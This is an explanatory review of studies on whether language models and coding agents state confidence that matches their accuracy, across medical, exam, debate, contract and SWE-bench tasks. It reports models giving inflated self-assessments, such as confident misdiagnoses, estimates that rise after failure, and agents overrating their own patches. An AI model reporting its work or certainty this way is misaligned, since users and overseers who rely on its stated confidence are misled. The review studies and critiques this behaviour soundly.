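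The logic puzzles come from the American law school admission test. One example is working out which students could give reports on which days under a list of rules. Hardly any of the models were close to the overall average. Four of them (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% on average, with an average confidence of 78%. GPT-4o was slightly more confident than o3 (86% against 82%), but it solved 36% of the puzzles while o3 solved 97%.

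In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models rated answers they had not written. The prompt supplied an answer, described it as the model's own earlier answer, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so a model that recognised every false one would average about 52%. The average for o3 was close to this, at 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it accepted nearly every answer. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears to be their own.

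Two exclusions could affect the results. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", although hedging is a way of expressing doubt.

The question format also varied. On the science, reading and logic questions, the models had to divide 100% among the possible answers, while on BoolQ they gave a single number. Dividing the probability makes a model account for the alternatives, which tends to lower its confidence, so the format may explain part of the underconfidence on the easy sets. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the logic questions used the same format and showed the most overconfidence.

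### LifeEval: the same question at different levels of difficulty

A reading test and a logic test differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which models guess a person's age at death, to vary only the difficulty. Widening the window for a correct guess from one year to 20 makes the question much easier without changing its subject or format.

For a person of sex *s* who has reached age *a*, the life tables give the chance that a guess of *k* falls within *r* years of the age at death:

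$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and *Sᵢ* is the chance that a person now aged *a* lives to age *i*. The second formula multiplies the chances of surviving each year in between.

When the window widened from one year to 20, the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose only a little over half as much as it should have. The models were overconfident on the hard one-year questions and underconfident on the easy 20-year ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

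The reasoning and chat models were about equally good at guessing, but they rated their guesses very differently. The last column shows how much the overconfidence gap grows as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means confidence does not fall at all.

| Model | Success rate | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
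| Reasoning models (average of five) | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Chat models (average of six) | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

Claude Haiku 3's slope of 0.996 means that its confidence stayed near 80% whether its guess had to be within one year of the correct answer or within 20. Yet its guesses were almost as good as Claude Sonnet 3.7's. A sensible guess requires only a rough idea of how long people live, and nearly every model came close to the best possible success rate of 56.8%. Estimating the probability that the guess is right also requires an idea of how much ages at death vary.

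Some models may have learned the life tables during training, since the tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 50% of o3's responses and about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The good ratings of these three models may reflect memory of the tables more than judgment about their own guesses.

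The check found strong evidence of the tables in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and the model was still well calibrated. Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of the tables, though this left 45 responses for DeepSeek-R1 and fewer for the other two models.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is statistical, and psychologists proposed it for people long before anyone tested language models. Harder questions directly reduce accuracy, but they change confidence only as far as the person or model notices the difficulty. Suppose that average confidence *c* depends on accuracy *x* in a straight line:

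$$c = a + bx \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{gap} = c - x = a - (1-b)x$$

If *b* is 1, the gap is the same at every level of difficulty, but if *b* is less than 1, the gap shrinks as accuracy rises and eventually turns negative. A straight line through LifeEval's easiest and hardest windows has *a* = 29 points and *b* = 0.56. On that line, confidence matches accuracy at about 66%, and the models are overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

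The crossing point differs between tests. On BoolQ, the models were still 10 points overconfident when 82% of their answers were right. The explanation accounts for the slope of the line but not its height. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may raise confidence overall if people prefer assured answers.

The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, because of the hard-easy effect. GPT-4o was 5 points underconfident on the science questions and 50 points overconfident on the logic puzzles. Changing the proportion of each kind in a test could produce almost any average in between, including zero.

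### Newer models in medicine

Later models also make confident errors, at least on difficult medical images. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) is a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports its results for 200 cases, 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, the model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or says "I don't know."

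A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. Answering "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

This score combines skill at diagnosis with skill at self-rating, so a low total can come from either. It also rewards something other than calibration. Suppose a diagnosis has a probability *q* of being correct and the model stakes *w* points on it. If medium ratings work like high ones on a smaller scale, the expected score is

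$$wq - w(1-q) = w(2q-1)$$

This is positive whenever *q* is above 50%, and it grows with the stake. A model that is 60% sure would do best by giving the highest rating, whereas under the Brier score it would do best by stating 60%. RadLE therefore mainly tests whether a model recognises when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Many of the models' stated confidence did not match their accuracy. According to the lab, several would have scored much higher if they had said "I don't know" more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models and models with special medical training, which tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

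The ranking also depended on the measure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing uncertain cases to a person.

Models' accuracy in radiology has risen quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 50 cases, each with a single diagnosis that could be established from the images. The best model initially got about 30% right. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that within three months Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists at 45% but well below qualified ones at 83%. The RadLE 2.0 results show that models with much better accuracy can still make many confident misdiagnoses. Whether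 calibration has improved is unclear, because the two versions used different cases and The Decoder's report gives no calibration error.

Stated confidence matched accuracy more closely on written exam questions. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) covers 172 questions from a specialty-training exam, in Spanish and English. In each language, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave 170 answers with at least 90% confidence, and all were correct. Another system, Jev, made more errors, but its confidence was close to its accuracy overall, with an overconfidence gap of −1.5 points in Spanish and 0 in English. Its ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.90.

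Other systems in the same study did worse. Microsoft-Decision-1 was about 7 points overconfident in both languages, and smaller models run locally had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

GPT-6 Sol's result is reassuring for users with similar questions, but the model gave at most two wrong answers in each language. That is too few to show whether its stated confidence would be lower on questions it can't answer. Testing this would require questions it often gets wrong.

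### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions by experts in mathematics, the humanities, the natural sciences and other fields. Each question has a clear answer that a quick internet search won't find. When the test came out, the leading models had low accuracy and poor calibration.

Scale AI, the data company that publishes the test's leaderboard, reports a calibration error as well as accuracy. According to Scale Labs, its research arm, this is a root-mean-square (RMS) error calculated from the confidence that the model states:

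$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares the differences, which gives more weight to large ones, so it is never smaller than ECE with the same bins. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. For comparison, the last column shows the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

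| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

The more accurate models generally have lower calibration errors, but this doesn't necessarily mean they have better self-knowledge. A model that is always certain has no self-knowledge, and its calibration error equals the share of questions it gets wrong. Its error therefore also falls as accuracy rises, as the last column shows.

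Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro improved most on the baseline of constant certainty, with errors about 20 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model in the table but improved on the baseline by only 4 points. Mistral Medium 3, which answered less than 5% of the questions correctly, improved on it by 18 points.

Accuracy has risen further since February. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. If a model with 55.5% accuracy gave 100% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be about 44.5, lower than any in the table. A record-low calibration error would therefore not prove that a model had become better at rating its answers.

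Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated this. The estimate covers only two subjects, and errors on that scale could not explain the large gaps between confidence and accuracy in the weakest models. They matter more for the strongest models, since some of the confident answers marked wrong may be correct.

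### Are the weakest models the most overconfident?

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people with little skill in an area tend to overestimate their ability in it. Researchers in two studies claim to have found a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 24,000 trials. In each trial, a model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

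| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 | 0.104 |

They conclude that overconfidence increases as competence falls. But among the first three models, the most accurate has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than the second most accurate. The pattern depends on Kimi K2, whose accuracy is suspiciously low. It got 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options, where random guessing would get about 25%. It also got only 3.9% on TriviaQA, while a later version, Kimi K2.5, got 24% on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The most likely explanation is that the software misread many of Kimi K2's answers.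 If so, much of its 72-point gap is measurement error.

Ghosh and Panday credit Claude Haiku 4.5 with adjusting its confidence to each question because its ratings had the largest standard deviation (a measure of spread), at 41. But the ratings averaged 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, so their standard deviation can't be above about 35. Either some of the recorded ratings were outside the scale or the calculation was wrong.

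*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about common ones such as Python.

The statistics in this study do not support its conclusion well. Its main correlation, 0.775, is between a model's performance and an "overestimation" score. The researchers calculated that score as the model's stated confidence minus its relative confidence (its score from pairwise comparisons of questions), but measuring overconfidence requires subtracting accuracy instead. The correlation is also positive, so overestimation in this sense rose with performance, which is the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger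 effect.

The study reports the same correlations and p-values for the comparison between models as for the comparison between languages. A correlation of 0.775 would be very strong evidence of a relationship across 37 languages, but across six models, one at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). The published p-value of about 0.00000002 therefore cannot be right for both.

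Relative confidence only ranks questions. A model could rate its chance of success as low on every question and still rank some above others, so an average score below its accuracy doesn't mean it is underconfident.

### The statistical objection

Even with sound data, a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in weaker models would not establish a Dunning-Kruger effect. Suppose a model states 85% confidence on every question. Its gap, confidence minus accuracy, is +55 points if it gets 30% of a test right, +25 at 60%, and −5 at 90%. The pattern needs no psychological explanation, because only accuracy changes.

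In Ghosh and Panday's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average confidence stayed between 96% and 99.5% on all four benchmarks, while its accuracy ranged from 57% to 88%. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 42 points on the hardest benchmark and 11 on the easiest.

Chance can produce the same pattern among models whose ratings are perfectly calibrated. Suppose several models each have a true success rate of 60% and rate themselves at 60%. On a test of 86 questions, the length of the logic set, luck will typically move each model's measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The unlucky models will look weaker and overconfident, and the lucky ones the reverse.

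The programming study acknowledges that its results might be purely statistical, as some researchers have argued about the Dunning-Kruger effect in people. The ratings would be no more useful in that case, because a model that always states 85% confidence is failing to judge its answers. But strong and weak models could fail equally at this. A Dunning-Kruger effect requires weak models to be worse at judging their own answers because they lack the skill needed both to answer correctly and to spot mistakes.

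Researchers could test this by giving each model questions matched to its ability, so that weak and strong models all get, say, 60% right. If the weaker models still had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, or a lower AUROC, differences in accuracy could not be the reason. Researchers could also measure competence on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same chance errors could not affect both measurements.

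Researchers could test this more directly by teaching a model COBOL without giving it any practice in rating its confidence. Before and after the training, the model would rate the same set of right and wrong COBOL answers. If learning the language helped it tell them apart, this would support the idea that the same skill underlies both solving problems and judging answers. If it solved more problems but was no better at recognising wrong answers, the statistical explanation would look stronger. The programming study proposes a similar experiment but does not run it. It does compare specialised models with general ones, but uses the same flawed overestimation score.

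Among existing results, LifeEval comes closest to comparing the confidence of models that perform equally well. Nearly all of its models had success rates of 53% to 55%, yet their average confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest success rate, 48%, but the gap between its confidence and its success rate was 11 points, compared with 27 for Claude Haiku 3. Differences in performance therefore can't explain the differences in confidence.

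The reasoning models generally had more accurate ratings on LifeEval, and several of them were also much better at the logic puzzles. This suggests that some more capable models are better at judging their answers, even where their answers are no better. Ghosh and Panday's correlations suggest the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of their four models, but its confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right.

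## Do models lower their self-ratings after doing badly?

A model can judge its own ability accurately and still mispredict its score on a test, because it may have little information about how hard the questions will be. After the test, it can also draw on its own work, including any guesses or dead ends. A student who expected 15 out of 20 and then guessed at half the questions should lower her estimate, even before anyone marks the paper. Comparing a model's estimates from before and after a test therefore tests whether it takes account of how its attempt went.

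*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests this on single problems. The researchers ask a model for a self-rating, have it solve the problem in a separate request, then show it the problem with its own answer and ask for a new rating. The model has still not been told whether its answer was right. Other researchers do tell the model its results, which makes a failure to revise the rating much harder to attribute to missing information.

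### People and chatbots on the same tests

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on three tests. In a game like Pictionary, participants named the objects in 20 rough sketches. In a trivia quiz, they answered 22 two-choice questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The third test had 30 two-choice questions about life at an unnamed university, and nobody could look up the answers.

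Each test began with a short practice round, after which participants saw the correct answers and predicted their score in the main round. They then took the main round without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. The two sketch-reading chatbots played 30 times each, and the four chatbots in the other tests took each one 100 times. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

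| Test | Participant | Predicted | Scored | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
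| University (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

The chatbots predicted too high a score in eight of the ten results. Only Claude Haiku then lowered its estimate, on both of its tests. ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs every time, although ChatGPT's rose by less than a quarter of a question on trivia and on the university questions. Claude Sonnet, which had predicted too low a score both times, also raised its estimates. Its new estimate was closer to its actual score on trivia but too high on the university questions.

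Gemini's result on the sketches was by far the worst. On average, it predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one, and then estimated more than 14. In 11 of its 30 games it got none right. Even the first estimate is hard to defend, because Gemini had just seen the answers to five practice sketches. If it did as badly on those as in the main round, it had missed nearly all of them. Its ratings of individual guesses still tended to be higher for correct guesses (AUROC 0.74, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.85), though only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct.

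Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the press release for the study, says that only the people seemed able to adjust, but Haiku did too. Trent Cash, the lead author, gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. The results for the university questions fit this pattern well, but those for the trivia quiz don't. People predicted their trivia scores accurately, then lowered their average estimate to 9.69, below the 11 expected from random guessing. Their ratings of individual trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.50, so they could not tell which answers were right.

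People may just become less confident after a run of difficult questions, whether or not they did worse than they expected. This makes their estimates more accurate if they started too high, but a lower estimate doesn't always mean they understand how well they did.

The researchers collected the data for these three tests between May 2024 and March 2025, using chatbots that are now old (GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Claude models from the 3.5 and 3.7 generations). As Cash and colleagues acknowledge, repeated runs of one chatbot are less informative than testing the same number of people, because a model tends to give similar answers each time. A hundred runs on the same 22 questions measure precisely how ChatGPT behaves on those questions, but don't show how it would behave on others.

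Newer results are more favorable to second estimates. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings made before and after answering, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. The later ratings were usually better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right. The improvements were generally modest and largest in mathematics.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A model can check the steps in a worked mathematics solution, but a guess of "fewer than 75" has no steps to check. This would also fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models were better calibrated on hard multiple-choice questions when they estimated their score without answering. But the explanation is speculative, because no experiment here varied the amount of checkable working while keeping the questions the same.

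### Two debaters, one winner

Researchers can detect overconfidence without an answer key if two models compete and only one can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between different models on six policy motions, using ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The two sides wrote their openings at the same time, so both gave their first rating before seeing any opposing argument. In later rounds, they could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not their opponent's speech from the current round.

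If one side has a 60% chance of winning, the other has a 40% chance, because the two must add up to 100%. For two debaters who state confidences $c_A$ and $c_B$, the total overstatement is therefore

$$c_A + c_B - 1$$

If both debaters claim a 75% chance of winning, their claims add up to 150%, which is 50 percentage points too high. If they are evenly matched, each is 25 points too high. If one of them actually has a 75% chance, that debater is right and the other is 50 points too high. The average overconfidence is 25 points in both cases, and it can be calculated without judging the debate. The average Brier score is also the same whoever wins. It is (0.25² + 0.75²) / 2, or about 0.31, compared with 0.25 if both had said 50%.

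The models' average confidence of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Exactly half of all debaters win, so their average overconfidence grew from about 23 percentage points to 33. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides were at least 75% confident of winning at the end.

Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong for a single debate. Each side had just written a speech that the other had not read, so two careful debaters could both have good reason to think that their latest speech had put them ahead. But if the ratings were calibrated, such cases would balance out over many debates, and the average rating would be close to 50% in every round.

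The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, which removes differences in skill:

| Condition | After opening | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical models, told that the sides were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical models, told that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Identical models, with both sides' ratings made public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

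The 50% condition is the most informative because the models began with the right average and moved away from it, though none of these debates ended with both sides above 75%. The condition also helps address a weakness in the design. The prompts described the ratings as bets and encouraged models to think of them as dollar amounts, but a larger bet doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability. The average opening bet was exactly 50% when models knew that figure, so they seem to have used the scale largely as a probability.

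The AI judges of the debates between different models often disagreed, and they favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. This makes it hard to tell who won a particular debate, and so whether the loser lowered its confidence. The preference for one side doesn't affect the average across both sides, because an advantage for one is an equal disadvantage for the other.

Confidence rose less when the prompt asked models to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might. Average confidence went from 67.0% to 70.1%, an increase of 3 points instead of the usual 10 or 11, but that was still about 20 points too high.

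### Can a model learn from an attempt without feedback?

A fair objection to both experiments is that nobody told the models how they were doing. Gemini named 20 sketches in the main round without learning that nearly all of its answers were wrong, and the debaters received no verdict between rounds. A model that mistakes an owl for a cat may be just as confident when it reviews its answer, because whatever caused the mistake is still there. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, similarly suggests in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* that a model might do better with "thousands or millions of trials".

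The objection would explain why estimates stay the same, but not why they rise. With no new information, Gemini had no reason to add more than four sketches to its estimate, and the opposing debaters had no reason to both become more confident. People took the same tests without feedback, yet their estimates became more accurate on the sketches and, less clearly, on the university questions.

Cash and colleagues tested whether producing answers improves a model's estimate of its score, not whether learning the score does. Their suggestion that language models lack the capacity to learn from their own experience therefore goes further than their evidence. Barkan and colleagues found that only one of ten models became substantially less overconfident as it worked through long coding tasks, but those models received no feedback either.

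### Nine contracts with results

Barkan and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. They first asked models to predict, without attempting the work, whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The stronger the Claude model, the less overconfident it was, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

They then turned some of these tasks into paid work. A model received nine contracts, one after another. For each, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. If the model accepted, it wrote the code, found out whether it had succeeded, and saw its total profit. All of this stayed in the conversation for the next contract.

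To fix the success rate at 50%, the researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a series of nine. The researchers adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. As with the advance predictions, they turned off hidden reasoning.

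Models responded to feedback very differently. GPT-4.1's predicted success rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average predicted success rate fell as low as 50%.

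A small change in confidence can have a large effect on decisions. When a contract wins or loses a dollar, an agent that maximizes expected profit accepts any contract it rates above 50%. The models were more cautious and required a higher probability of success. Suppose a model's cut-off is 75%. If experience lowers its rating of a typical contract from 80% to 70%, it will start to decline contracts it would have accepted before, even though its rating is still 20 points too high. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with this kind of cut-off, so their mistakes came mainly from their estimates rather than from a failure to act on them.

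Declining more contracts is not enough to make a profit. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract or a random half of them. It makes 20 cents per contract if it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 50 cents if it judges every task correctly. The successful models already rated solvable tasks somewhat higher than unsolvable ones, but at first they accepted too many contracts to benefit. Their AUROC improved only slightly with experience. Feedback changed their overall confidence, and therefore their decisions, much more than it changed how they ranked the tasks.

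Before the ninth contract, the models had seen only eight results at most, and fewer if they had declined any contracts, since those gave no result. If a model starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it as much weight as eight successes in ten earlier tasks, four more successes and four failures should lower the estimate to 12 out of 18, or 67%. So a model could learn sensibly from its results and still predict above 50%. GPT-4.1's nearly constant predictions are harder to defend, especially because the models were told in the instructions that a failure after accepting "indicates that you were overconfident". We also can't tell from the experiment whether the Sonnet models would have become more cautious without that hint.

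### A longer record

Models can benefit from a much longer record of results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stored a model's past tasks along with its stated confidence, whether it succeeded, and a short lesson that it wrote after learning the result. When the model finishes a new task and rates its work, the system finds the 50 most similar past cases, taking into account both the task and the confidence. It calculates the success rate in those cases, then shows the model the record and asks for a new rating. The final figure is the average of the two:

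$$\text{confidence} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{past success rate} + \text{revised rating})$$

If a model rates itself at 90% on a type of task it has solved 60% of the time, and lowers its rating to 70% after being shown that record, the final figure is 65%.

The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks ranging from multiple-choice questions to long agent tasks. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method ranked successes above failures at least as well as agreement among ten samples did. It also had a much lower expected calibration error, and its calibration kept improving as the record grew.

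These findings partly answer the objection about feedback, because they show that a model's past results contain information that its first rating misses. They are weaker evidence that the model itself learns to be less confident. Half of the final figure is a calculated success rate, which would correct an inflated rating even if the model ignored its record. Zhang and colleagues also found that another model's record usually worked almost as well, except where the two models made different mistakes. Much of the information in the record is therefore about which tasks are hard for models in general, rather than about one model's particular weaknesses.

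## Can agents judge whether they will succeed, or have succeeded, at a coding task?

In the most detailed experiment on this question, three coding agents greatly overestimated how much of their work would succeed, and their ratings were barely useful for telling good work from bad. Faulty tests explain part of the overestimate, but probably not most of it. Newer models are also overconfident, though mostly by smaller margins.

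Kaddour and colleagues ran the experiment on a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task in the sample. A typical task requires changes to about 107 lines of code in four files, and an attempt could take about 15 minutes. An attempt succeeded if it passed hidden tests.

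The ratings came from a separate run of the same model, so GPT rated GPT's work and Claude rated Claude's. The rater could read the project's files and the history of past changes, but couldn't run any code. The researchers asked for ratings at three points:

- Before the work, the rater saw the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the record of the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
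- After the work, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), already applied to the project.

Kaddour and colleagues call the result P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", after the older P(IK). But the procedure is closer to one programmer reviewing another's code than to self-assessment. The run that produced a patch may include a record of where the agent guessed that a reviewer can't see from the patch alone.

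### Ratings before and after the work

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In their ratings after the work, the models were overconfident by 38, 55 and 34 points. Gemini's ratings before the work averaged 99%, so they could vary little between tasks.

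Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and all six sets of ratings in the table did worse. GPT's ratings before the work had the best score, 0.33, and Gemini's ratings before the work had the worst, 0.77.

For all three models, the ratings made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the later rater could see everything the earlier one saw, plus the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the rater from the task's difficulty. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the rater gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine would be hard to know. After seeing the patch, a rater said the logic "seems sound" and gave it 82%. The patch failed, although the paper doesn't say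 whether the engine setting's name was the reason.

The evidence for this advantage is weak. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Gemini's is only 0.02. If there were no real difference, the earlier ratings would still discriminate better for all three models about one time in eight, and more often if the models find the same tasks confusing. The paper says that earlier ratings "tend" to discriminate better, but the abstract on the ICLR website leaves out that qualification. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help.

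Ratings made before the work can only reflect how hard the task is for that model. That can be enough for a high AUROC. In a simulation in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a score based only on whether each issue is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 across all runs, but 0.50 when ranking two runs on the same issue. Such a score could help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of two patches for the same issue to accept.

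Kaddour and colleagues had only one attempt per task from each model, so their AUROCs can't separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the attempt. Before starting work, the three models had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of each task and has an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. This suggests that the models missed a lot about the tasks, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

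### Ratings during the work

| Model | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Average ratings fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". GPT's and Gemini's ratings moved closer to their true success rates, while Claude's fell to 10 points below its true rate. But ratings fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Claude's fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points, against 38 in failed ones), so a user who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped a somewhat larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones.

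Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two, which suggests that its later confidence ratings were somewhat informative. But with only 22 successes, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.64 is about ±0.14.

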